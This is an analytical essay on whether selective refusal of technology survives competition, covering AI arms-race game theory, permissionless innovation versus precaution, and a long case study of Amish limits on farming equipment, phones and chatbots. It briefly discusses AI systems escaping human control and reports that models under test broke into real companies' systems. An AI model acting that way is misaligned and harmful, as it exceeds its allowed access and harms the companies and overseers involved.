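In *From AGI to ASI*, a report for Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply Dafoe's theory directly. They consider how AI might develop from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. A deliberate slowdown is one of the seven possible bottlenecks they list, but they think economic pressure, political pressure and international races may override it, and development may move to countries with weaker oversight. They call harmonised international standards an elusive and perhaps unrealistic target.

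The report does leave room for refusal. A large accident, or a credible near miss, could change public opinion and the law enough to make further development politically or commercially infeasible. Dafoe co-wrote the report, so although it extends his theory to a new case, it is not an independent test of that theory.

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development meets five conditions that together produce what he calls a structural tragedy. Several independent actors face a choice that can harm others, each does better by taking the harmful option whatever the rest do, all would be better off if everyone held back, and enforcement is difficult. He also argues that AI development is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because civilian and military AI are hard to separate, violations are hard to detect, and entering the field is comparatively cheap.

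If these conditions hold, the conclusion follows almost automatically, because they describe a prisoner's dilemma that nobody can easily police. The dispute is about whether AI meets them. Dasdan's main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. This fits the theory well, but it is weak evidence about countries at peace, because two armies at war are under about as much competitive pressure as anyone can be.

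Dasdan's other main example helps advocates of limits more than he intends. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, yet people work roughly twice the hours he expected. Dasdan blames competition between firms, since a firm that cuts hours while its rivals expand will lose business. But research he cites shows that annual hours in industrial countries fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, although progress has largely stalled since the 1970s. The same literature attributes most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. Dasdan considers such rules costly, partial and liable to erode, but they have protected some free time from competition for decades.

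### Which game are the countries playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows progress, any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so each does as little safety work as it can. The result depends heavily on this definition, which counts a rival's lead as a loss but leaves out the risk that a country's own system causes a disaster.

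*The Manhattan Trap* takes that danger into account. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will build it, even though they know it might destroy humanity. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, they would have reason to stop. On this account, each country needs to trust the other's restraint but doesn't have to put humanity's interests above its own.

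The work is more pessimistic about AI in general. Military and civilian systems look alike and will spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would need extensive access. It expects superintelligence projects to be easier to distinguish, and no economy would yet depend on them. Refusing one extreme capability is therefore more promising than trying to control everyday uses.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat the type of game as something that can change. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe seems bad enough, both pause even without trust. If it seems less serious than losing, both race, especially when they are evenly matched. Between these extremes, under some conditions each state pauses only if it trusts the other, and under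 others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller advantage for the winner and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain.

Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The authors admit that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but argue that they are improving because more people see the danger. Their evidence, mainly opinion polls and open letters, shows growing concern. But the model depends on what governments believe, and governments may weigh a rival's lead differently from poll respondents.

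### Does refusing rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) accepts that AI matters for national security but denies that countries become more secure by dropping their rules. He calls the belief that they do the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three promises made by its supporters.

Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to gain a lasting lead, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that gave up safeguards for a lead of a few months would soon be left with neither. But rapid spread can also support Dafoe's argument. If rivals can copy a capability within months, one country's refusal will not keep others from having it for long, and a country that stops may fall behind as quickly as others catch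 up.

Deregulation is also supposed to speed up innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he cites a review of environmental regulation which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. That finding is a good reason to doubt that every rule greatly harms competitiveness, but it is weaker evidence about bans, because a factory that has to filter its smoke can still sell its products.

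The remaining promise is greater security. In the near term, Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Later it could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it could lead states to deploy systems they can't control. A country may therefore win the race and be less secure than before. If he is right, some safeguards are worth having even when rivals do without them, so those safeguards pose no dilemma. His argument best supports accepting AI with changes. Outright refusal remains about as vulnerable to competition as Dafoe said.

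### What the theory predicts

If Dafoe is right, the power of a technology should matter more in the long run than how strongly people object to it. Limits on technologies that give rivals little advantage should last. Limits on weapons, or on tools that make a whole economy more productive, should weaken as the refusers fall further behind. Groups with some protection, such as an ocean or a stronger state, should hold out longer than exposed ones and change quickly when that protection fails.

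The theory predicts that a small community within a larger country will relax its rules first where members earn their living, because that is where they face competitors. The community can still grow if births and retention outweigh its losses. Among companies and states, agreements to hold back should last longest when the parties can detect or punish violations, and should fail when one side could secretly gain a decisive lead.

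Supporters of the theory can explain away any limit that has survived by saying that competition is not yet strong enough. A fair test therefore has to judge how useful the technology was, and how exposed the group was to competition, without relying on whether the limit survived. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a group that refused a plainly useful technology for generations, while competing openly with people who used it, and kept its income, security and members. Limits that collapsed without pressure from rivals would also count against the theory, since something other than competition must have ended them.

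## The case that screening costs more than it protects

Some critics worry less that selective adoption would fail under competition than that it would work, because people would then go without technologies that do more good than harm. They want societies to allow new technologies by default and correct problems as they appear.

### Permission by default

This view is best known as permissionless innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) uses the term to mean that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance must make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm.

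The philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) also places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. More argues that decision-makers should estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and treat its risks on the same basis as natural ones, such as infection and famine. They should restrict an activity only if the possible harm is reasonably likely and severe, and they should arrange in advance to revisit the decision.

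More wrote this as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which has several versions. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 supports precautions before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder, covering only serious or irreversible damage and calling for cost-effective measures, so it is not very far from More's position. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) concedes that precaution is not always as rigid as its critics suggest, and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

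Thierer accepts some precaution. Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks early restrictions might make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He also thinks precaution is often wiser when families, businesses and other groups choose it than when the law imposes it on everyone. He would therefore have little objection to an Amish district refusing the telephone, but he objects to a legislature refusing a technology on behalf of a whole country.

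Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, applied the idea to AI before a US House subcommittee. He contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. He wanted Congress to override state rules on developing the most advanced models, but to let states keep punishing harmful uses afterwards under their ordinary consumer protection and discrimination laws. Although he is a leading advocate of permission by default, he also wanted federal standards bodies to oversee the safety and security of those models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do it.

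### Benefits that nobody sees

People injured by a technology that an official approved know whom to blame, but people who would have been helped by one that an official refused usually never find out. If officials respond to blame, they will refuse too often. Econlib (2007), commenting on More's principle, makes the underlying point that progress people never see because they did not allow a change is as much a loss as the losses they do see.

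A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a technology will bring 10 units of benefit if it turns out well and 30 units of harm if it turns out badly. Approving it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a bad outcome is below 25 per cent. An official who notices only a tenth of the forgone benefit will refuse unless that chance is below about 3 per cent.

The premise about visibility is only partly true. A company that wants to sell a product can see its own forgone profits and will tell officials about them. AI developers have readily described what their systems could do for medicine or science.

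Real losses are much harder to measure. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test, and later allowed it to return with only limited results. Thierer presents this as a precautionary rule that kept a useful service from consumers. Measuring the loss would require knowing how many customers would have learned something useful in the meantime, and how many would have misread a result and acted on it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) repeats a larger claim by the writer J. Storrs Hall, that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. A learning curve is the tendency of costs to fall as makers gain experience. If Hall is right, delay also deprives people of later improvements, but any estimate of that loss depends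 on guessing how far costs would have fallen.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates what people would lose if superintelligence were delayed. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. In his simplest model, a person has *m* years left without superintelligence and would have *L* years if it arrived safely and conquered disease and ageing. If it has a probability *p* of killing everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*)*L* > *m*, or *p* < 1 − *m*/*L*. Bostrom's assumptions put this limit at about 97 per cent, which requires *L* to be about 33 times *m*. A person with 40 years left would have to live more than 1,300 years instead.

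Critics objected more to the framing than to the math. One commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it a correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper tests a single ethical stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and that this stance might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

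The 97 per cent figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, whereas most supporters of screening want to wait and learn. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly 4 per cent of people now alive would die during a five-year wait and lose their chance of a very long life. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, waiting is better for existing people on average, provided the delay brings the risk below about 17 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models include progress in safety, and under many of their assumptions the best policy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how much safer it makes the technology, which nobody can measure in advance.

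The losses from screening also depend on how much people refuse. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies. This is a serious objection to a general halt but a weaker one to selective adoption. The Amish, for example, refuse the public grid but run their tools and washing machines by other means.

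### Forecasts that failed

Anyone who judges a technology early has to predict its effects, and the record of such predictions is poor. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of solar power. For over a decade, forecasters repeatedly predicted that its growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. At that rate an industry grows more than ninefold in ten years, so a planner who believed the forecasts would have badly underestimated what solar power could contribute.

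Koopman and Frazier make the same charge about AI in *The problem with pausing data centers*. In 2023 more than 31,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none did. Three years later, arguing against a bill to halt data centre construction, Koopman and Frazier say that "nothing fundamentally broke" and that safety improved because companies released their models and fixed what went wrong.

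Three years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence against the signatories' warning of a risk than they may seem, because someone who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance still thinks it probably won't happen. Koopman and Frazier also wrote that AI's troubles were familiar human failures, "not systems escaping human control". A few months later, in the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems. These break-ins were not the catastrophe the signatories feared, but they are hard to describe as ordinary misuse by people.

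Poor foresight does not clearly favour permission by default. The solar forecasters underestimated how fast a technology would spread, and officials who make that mistake about a harmful technology will act too late. Permission by default also relies on the prediction that people will notice any serious harm while they can still reverse it.

A better response to bad forecasting is to make early decisions provisional. The Amish let members try a device and judge it by experience, so they live with a wrong guess for a few years at most. More's rule about revisiting decisions has a similar purpose, although it applies to restrictions rather than permissions. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build strong regulatory institutions now, with flexible powers and access to companies' information, and leave most decisions about AI until they know more. Winter and Bullock expect this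 to cost taxpayers some money but place almost no burden on innovation. The burden on companies would presumably grow once officials began to use the powers.

### Power for whoever runs the screen

Thierer also complains that established businesses exploit fears of new technology to protect older products. He cites the taxi commissions across the United States that tried to stop Uber and Lyft. In his 2025 testimony he quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", meaning that a large company can afford to comply with complicated rules and a small one may not be able to. Koopman and Frazier likewise warn that limits on data centres would let whoever controls the permits ration progress.

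Some critics think a slowdown would help the companies that asked for it, because it could entrench the leading laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down on their own. He accused companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

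Liability makes a company pay for the damage its product does, without giving anyone a veto over the product. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability suits harms that courts can trace and money can repair. It does much less to deter a disaster that would cost more than the company owns, because the company would not pay the excess.

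The worry about capture is most convincing when screening is binding. The American assessment office and the Danish panels could not block a rival's product, so an established company had less to gain by influencing them. In an Amish district, the screeners do have power over their neighbours. The MIT Press Reader says that church leaders often influence members more through informal conversations than through formal procedures. That influence is hard to challenge because there may be no ruling to appeal.

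But permission by default also gives power to the companies that build models, because without screening before release, they decide what a model can do and when the public gets it. People can refuse to buy it, but they may still have to deal with employers, schools and scammers who use it. Voters can at least remove legislators. Thierer is right that officials may serve established firms, but that is a reason to publish the officials' evidence and limit their powers rather than to leave the choice with the firms.

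### What the Amish give up

The Amish show that thorough screening can harm the people who live under it. Lindsay Ems is sympathetic to the Amish but concedes drawbacks that include limited medicine, strict gender roles and shunning. Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, at about age 14.

Kevin Kelly makes a general argument from these losses in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010) and in *Why Technology Can't Fulfill*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He describes a visit from an Amish man whom he calls Leon Hoffman. Hoffman had skipped high school but was attending college in his thirties, and he hoped to become perhaps the first Amish doctor. Kelly asked whether the good things in Amish life could survive if children stayed at school until tenth grade. Hoffman replied that hormones arrive at about ninth grade, and that teenagers learn more by doing real work than by sitting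 at desks. Kelly sympathised, but high school had shown him possibilities he had never imagined. He asks what an Amish community offers a mathematical genius, or someone who wants to spend all day composing music. In his view the Amish "trade discovery for contentment", for their children as well as for themselves.

Kelly adds that the Amish depend on outsiders to live as they do. They do not mine the metal in their mowers, refine their kerosene, make their solar panels or train their doctors, and they do not serve in the armed forces. If they had to supply all of this themselves, he thinks, their way of life would collapse. Inventors enlarge everyone's choices, including those of the Amish, whereas self-limiting groups use inventions but add few of their own. He concludes that people have a moral obligation to increase the amount of technology in the world.

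Kelly argues that people prefer wider choices, citing the hippies who left their communes, as he did, and migration from villages to cities. People are moving to cities, but his figure of more than two million a day cannot be right, since it would empty the world's countryside in about five years. Hoffman, by contrast, estimated that only two or three of about 300 friends his age had left the Amish. Many of these friends had tried outside life before baptism, although someone who left school at 14 has few qualifications for any other life.

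Dependence on outsiders is a weaker charge. Almost everyone relies on goods that other people invented and made, and the Amish pay for theirs. Kelly is right that the whole world could not live like the Amish, but hardly any advocate of selective adoption proposes that. The charge about children is more serious, but it concerns schooling and gender roles more than screening technology. A city council could test AI tools for a year and withdraw the bad ones without limiting anyone's schooling. The Amish may find it harder to separate screening from schooling if limited schooling helps keep members in a church that can enforce its rules.

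Kelly also has reservations about permitting technology. He admits that it can feel like entrapment, and he wants to avoid things that close off other people's options, such as weapons.

### Which AI capabilities suit which approach

Permission by default seems right for abilities such as translating, tutoring and summarising documents. Mistakes are mostly small and easy to notice, a school can stop using a bad tutor, and a long delay would deprive many people of help. Provisional trials would catch much of the harm with few drawbacks.

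If an AI model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the harm would be tangible, irreversible and possibly catastrophic, and few people have a legitimate need for such help. By Thierer's own tests, this capability belongs in the same category as uranium and bazookas.

Thierer's tests do not settle what to do about systems that might escape human control. An escape would be catastrophic and irreversible, which favours precaution, but people disagree about whether it is probable or near, and Thierer does not rank the tests against each other. Max More gives priority to irreversible harms, but also to immediate and more certain ones. Someone who expects clear warnings, with time to act on them, can reasonably let developers continue and correct problems later, while someone who doubts that there will be a second chance should want systems examined before they are built.

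The two sides disagree for another reason about AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Thierer argues that precaution generally makes no sense for some harms, including psychological ones. But Amish churches restricted cars and telephones largely because they feared that people would grow apart, a loss that is gradual and hard to prove in any one case. Thierer would presumably not object if a family or church that shares this fear refused AI companions now. He would object if a legislature banned them for everyone, even though a ban might most benefit children whose parents never considered whether to refuse them.

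## Did Amish limits hold under market pressure?

For generations, Amish churches have kept rules against cars, television and public electricity while their members sold milk, furniture and building work in competition with people who have all three. Many of these rules have survived, though members follow them unevenly, and few researchers have measured whether the rules still achieve what the churches intend.

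### A growing church

The Amish population is growing. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Over the same period, the number of church districts rose from 2,363 to 3,285. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. Very few people join from outside.

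The Amish settlement in Holmes County, Ohio, has grown from 13 districts in 1920 to nearly 270 today, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community*. In a 1932 thesis on the county, Lyle Fletcher had doubted that the Amish could continue once cars and good roads had ended their isolation.

Population growth, however, is poor evidence that any particular rule held. The college counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, which excludes car-driving groups such as the Beachy Amish. If a district allowed cars, it would drop out of the count, and the rule against cars would still seem to have survived everywhere. Most other rules could change, or members could quietly ignore them, without affecting the total.

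The Quakers, who also once dressed plainly and expelled members for breaking the rules, did worse than the Amish at keeping their young people. Hickey (2011), in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, recounts that Quaker communities lost young people throughout the nineteenth century. Some relaxed their rules to keep members, and others kept their rules and died out. Hickey attributes part of the difference between the Quakers and the Amish to how people joined and left. Quaker children were members by birth and never had to choose, and expelled adults could keep their ties to family and friends. Amish teenagers can try outside life before baptism, but they may lose those ties if they leave afterwards.

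In Ohio, the strictest Amish churches lose the smallest share of their children, the opposite of what we would expect if restrictions drove people away. The table combines retention rates that Hickey takes from Charles Hurst and David McConnell's *An Amish Paradox* (2010) with birth rates that Amish America reports from a 2025 directory. The last column is the product of the two.

| Ohio affiliation | Births per mother | Share of children retained, 2005 | Children retained per mother |
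|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver, or Dan (very conservative) | 7.8 | 97% | 7.6 |
| Old Order | 6.1 | 86% | 5.2 |
| New Order (more permissive) | 5.8 | 60% | 3.5 |

The two sets of figures are twenty years apart, so the last column is only a rough guide. High retention may also reflect how hard it is to leave. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist of the Amish, points out in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* that leaving is a smaller change for young people from progressive families, because similar churches that permit cars will take them. But a church can evidently set strict limits and still keep its members.

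The affiliations differ widely in what they allow. According to Nolt, Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone and ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. McDowell News' *Beyond the Barn* describes the Troyers, a New Order family in Pennsylvania who use telephones, electric lighting and battery-powered bicycles, and whose machines make more than 1.4 million feet of rope a month. Swartzentruber women in Holmes County have 10.4 children on average. Differences in growth between affiliations may therefore be making the Amish as a whole stricter, even while individual churches relax their rules.

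### Leaving the farm

In 1965, 71 per cent of the men in the Holmes County settlement were farmers or farm labourers. In the 2025 directory, 11.4 per cent of household heads who listed an occupation worked in agriculture, and a third of the men worked in carpentry or construction. The shift away from farming has gone further in Geauga County, Ohio, where 5.5 per cent farm, than in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, where 41 per cent do.

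Scarce land probably explains more of the shift away from farming than competition from farmers with better machines. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, found 260 farmers in the Geauga settlement's 1973 directory and 269 in the 1993 one, but farmers' share of household heads fell from 31 to 17 per cent. Large families had apparently filled the available farmland. A farmer there needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage earner needs only two to four to graze the family's horses.

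Low milk prices have also driven people out of dairy farming. The Associated Press article *Under pressure, Amish farmers begin to exit dairy business* (2017) describes Elmer Petersheim, a Lancaster County farmer who had fallen into debt after milk prices had been low in seven of the previous eight years. He had seen others sell their cows or turn to growing vegetables and tobacco.

Market pressure ended at least one Amish rule. Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication, according to Greksa and Korbin, but by 1993 a third of Geauga's Amish household heads worked in factories, lumber yards or mills. Younger generations in Geauga still left the church less often than older ones, although many scholars had feared that children would leave once their fathers worked among outsiders. About 30 per cent of people born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with 5 per cent of those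 born between 1958 and 1967.

Comparisons of farming and non-farming families give conflicting results. An older Lancaster study found that children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave, while a later one in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana found no significant difference. In Geauga, 15 per cent of farming families had at least one adult child outside the church, compared with 13 per cent of factory and lumber families and 12 per cent of construction families. The figure was 42 per cent for men with less common or unclassifiable jobs, a difference that remains unexplained. At least in Geauga, abandoning the rule against factory work did not have the consequences people feared.

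Trades seem to weaken a church's influence over how its members work. Nolt told McDowell News that Amish farmers can learn from their grandparents, but no one has inherited wisdom about "how to be an Amish solar installer", so the industry has more influence over how they work. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the Amish were adopting new technology faster, partly because more of them ran businesses. In Amish America's *Donald Kraybill on Simply Amish*, Kraybill says the growing gap between technology at work and at home indicates that the church's authority is shrinking to the home and family.

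The theory that competition defeats selective adoption predicts this pattern, since members face competitors at work and not at home. Farms are a partial exception. In *Performing Amish Agrarianism*, Welk-Joerger (2021) visited 84 Amish dairy farms with salesmen from a feed company and found that churches often held farmers to stricter standards than shop owners, even though dairying was a difficult business. One farmer complained that lumber companies could use computerised cutting machines with little controversy. The churches seem to regulate farming more strictly because they value it as a way of life. But strict rules for farms will affect fewer people each year if members keep moving into trades with looser rules.

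### The dairy bargain

Amish dairy farmers stored milk in metal cans, which they stood in cool water until a truck came. From the 1950s, buyers and health authorities increasingly wanted bulk tanks, which refrigerate and stir the milk until a tanker collects it. The tanks cool milk faster, which slows the growth of bacteria, and a tanker is cheaper to run than a truck full of cans. But the tanks normally needed electricity, and buyers also wanted to collect milk on Sundays, when the Amish do not do business.

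Milk buyers in Lancaster County had reason to compromise because Amish farms supplied a good deal of the milk. In 1963, new health regulations required brighter lighting in barns and milk houses, and many people thought only electrified farms could comply. Sealtest, a dairy company, asked experts to design lighting and refrigeration that Amish farmers could accept, and displayed the models, according to Lancaster Farming (1963). Lancaster churches adopted bulk tanks in the late 1960s, according to Amish America's *Amish milk cans*, which draws on Kraybill's work. They kept their day of rest, and the milk truck comes on any day but Sunday, according to Amish America's *The Amish Dairy*.

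The farmers of Ontario had a weaker position. By 1976 less than 6 per cent of the province's marketed milk travelled in cans, and the Ontario Milk Marketing Board ordered everyone to switch to bulk tanks by 31 October 1977. Nurse's *Regulating the Old Orders* gives the best account of the dispute. Farmers who used cans already received 35 cents less per hundredweight and paid haulers 50 cents more, so refusing bulk tanks cost them 85 cents per hundredweight. The Amish and some Old Order Mennonites argued that their milk met the same standards as everyone else's. Newspapers and many of their readers sided with them, at a time when the government was urging people to save energy.

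The board delayed the deadline but kept its rule. It let farmers run the tanks from petrol or diesel engines, so they could stay in the market without connecting to the public grid. The Amish rule against the grid survived, but the community lost members. Some farmers accepted the engines. Others switched to cream, which they could still ship in cans, or gave up dairying. Seven Amish farmers had already left with their families for Pennsylvania.

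The compromise seems to have served the older purpose well for those who accepted the tanks. Welk-Joerger reports that accepting the required equipment led to an increase in full-time Amish dairies, which kept more parents and children working together at home. If farmers had refused the equipment completely, they might have kept the rule about machinery but lost their farms.

Stricter groups refused bulk tanks and sold their milk to cheese plants at lower prices. They could do this only as long as plants kept accepting milk in cans. An economist quoted in *Eastern Coop Says New Rule to Hasten Necessity of Bulk Tank* (1970) expected a change in federal pricing rules to hasten the closure of plants that received cans in the New York and New Jersey market. By 1993, only two creameries in Minnesota still accepted cans (Steil, *Vanishing creameries in rural Minnesota noted*).

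In late 2018 a Wisconsin cheese company told a dozen or so Amish farmers that it would stop buying their milk because its new supplier did not accept it. The supplier's reasons included poor quality and the farmers' reluctance to allow Sunday collection, according to The Bullvine. About 700 Wisconsin dairy farms of all kinds had closed that year, so refusing technology was not the only cause of trouble. Amish farmers near Cashton, Wisconsin, were better protected. The Amish there owned a cheese plant building and contracted with an outside couple to run the business, which took milk from about 300 Amish farms. The publisher of a dairy newsletter estimated that roughly 12,000 of the country's 40,000 dairy farms were Amish, a large share for such a small population.

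Amish farmers did not always follow the rules. A Pennsylvania farmer whom Welk-Joerger calls Jonas was supposed to clear manure with a fork. She and a salesman surprised him doing it with a motorised loader, and he jumped down nervously. Another farmer, Eli, combined several approved machines into a wagon that mixed cattle feed. After a minister objected, the church voted to let Eli keep it, with only the minister against. Eli then built a shed over the wagon to hide it from the road. An outsider might have taken him for a rule-breaker like Jonas, although Eli had his church's consent.

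### From the telephone shanty to the mobile phone

Telephones are the clearest case of a limit that survived in some form while its purpose became harder to protect. Lancaster families had replaced home telephones with shared ones at the ends of their lanes. Business owners then gradually moved theirs closer to their shops, and in the early 1990s builders began using cell phones on sites that had no landline. Each step was small and made business sense, but together they led from a shared phone at the end of the lane to one that a user could carry in a pocket.

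In 2007, Amish bishops strongly disapproved of cell phones but did not know which members owned them (Peaceful Societies, 2007). Nolt reports that by 2015 cell phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least a decade, while in large parts of the Amish world nobody had ever used one.

Ems based her finding that people owned cell phones their churches forbade on fieldwork that included interviews with about 30 influential Amish people, according to The MIT Press Reader. The fieldwork shows that such ownership was not rare in the settlements she studied, but it does not establish how common it was. One business owner's case, in Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech*, shows how much technology such an arrangement can allow. His construction company had a website and trucks that he owned but did not drive. One of his sons, who had not joined the church, drove the trucks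 and used design software. His wife had a smartphone at home to keep in touch with distant relatives, which is hard to justify as a business need.

Other owners found ways to stay in business with fewer concessions. A furniture maker whom Ems calls Daniel had no internet or email when his customers moved their ordering online. He now uses PcFreeMail, a service that lets people exchange emails through a fax machine or a word processor. Orders arrive on the fax in his office, more slowly than they would by computer.

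Nobody knows whether such compromises will be enough. The psychologist Charles Jantzi argued in 2017 that social media might undermine values central to Amish culture in a way earlier technologies had not. In Anabaptist World, the historian David Weaver-Zercher mentions an Amish man who regularly texts a distant friend, wishes he did it less, and said, "It's going to be the end of Amish life." Weaver-Zercher himself expects the Amish to come to terms with phones and computers.

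Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews use "kosher" phones, which meet their religious authorities' standards. *Mobile internet is worse than the internet; it can destroy our community* (2019) compares Haredi and Old Order Amish women, using observation, interviews and a survey. The Amish women mostly did without cell phones, and the Haredi women used only kosher ones. Both groups refused smartphones, which they considered impure and blamed for distracting people from friends and family. Refusal may look stronger in this study than in Ems's research partly because Ems spoke mainly to leaders and business owners, who had more to gain from a phone. Approving phones in advance also gives a community a clearer standard than the Amish often have, since many Amish churches were still arguing about cell phones after members had bought them.

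### AI arrives by telephone

Erik German's article in New York Magazine, *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), describes an Old Order church in Holmes County that forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and filtered internet access. Some of its members use AI chatbots to draft contracts, write emails and make spreadsheets.

Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company, told German that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors". He was talking about digital tools in general, so his remark doesn't show that he needs AI. Daniel's furniture business survives with a fax machine, but Wengerd does state and federal work, which may leave him less choice. MIT Technology Review reports that bishops limit how large companies can grow, so Amish shops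 tend to have ten or fewer employees. Wengerd's company has about 30, so that limit has evidently not held everywhere.

His relative Lewis Wengerd, 21, needed to research an excavating machine for his employer but had no computer at hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. The number connects callers to a chatbot with a synthetic voice. He kept the rule against smartphones, but that rule had worked partly by limiting what a phone could do, and a company can now add new abilities to even an old phone through a phone call. To keep chatbots out, a church would have to restrict whom members may call, which a minister could hardly check.

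The Wengerds say the limits still protect their homes. Lewis's brother John, 19, told German that he cannot lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions, because he only has access at work. Lewis's telephone call suggests that this protection depends more on habit than on the device. Daniel Wengerd, a church minister and not the furniture maker, has used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine's note. This was harmless and amused her, but it had nothing to do with business.

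Few Amish people have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Holmes County Amish have internet access, and that under 10 per cent of those who do have tried generative AI. This implies that under 5 per cent of the settlement has tried it, or fewer than 2,000 of about 40,000 people. Yoder's estimates do not come from a survey, and young people who have not yet joined the church may use AI more than their parents do.

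### The shelter around the Amish

The Amish do not bear all the consequences of refusing technology, because outsiders defend them, treat them in hospital and drive them to work. Some also share ownership of a business with outsiders. According to Nolt, a company in which non-Amish partners hold 51 per cent may operate well outside the Ordnung, because the Amish partner has given up control.

Governments have also made exceptions. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that states could not force Amish children to attend school beyond eighth grade. Canada exempted Old Order groups from its public pension plan, which they opposed because they look after their own members. But such exemptions depend on politics. Ontario refused an exemption for milk cans, and some families cited compulsory workers' compensation as a reason for moving to Belize (Nurse describes both disputes).

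Outside customers provide much of the income. The Troyers' rope business has about 3,000 wholesale accounts, including a national chain of farm stores. Hundreds of thousands of tourists visit Holmes County each year, many presumably to see the horses and buggies, so refusing cars brings in some money as well as costing some.

The Amish also help one another's businesses survive. When a business struggles, the church may appoint one trustee and the owner another, and those two pick a third. The three then help run the business. A banker who had lent to Amish farmers for decades told Welk-Joerger that he had never written off an Amish loan. He added that income from other family businesses often helped keep the dairies going, and that he sometimes wondered why the owners still milked cows.

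The Amish are therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that competition defeats selective adoption. They have refused useful technologies for generations and kept their members, but a state and an economy that use those technologies have protected them. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that a community inside a richer and more powerful society can maintain demanding limits for a long time if it bargains over them and its members support each other.

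### Erosion or adaptation?

Researchers could easily mistake the erosion of Amish limits for adaptation. Billig and Zook (2017), in *The Functionalist Problem in Kraybill's Riddle of Amish Culture*, complain that scholars tend to find a useful purpose behind everything the Amish do. A scholar who does this will interpret each relaxed rule as an adaptation. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand what would count as erosion.

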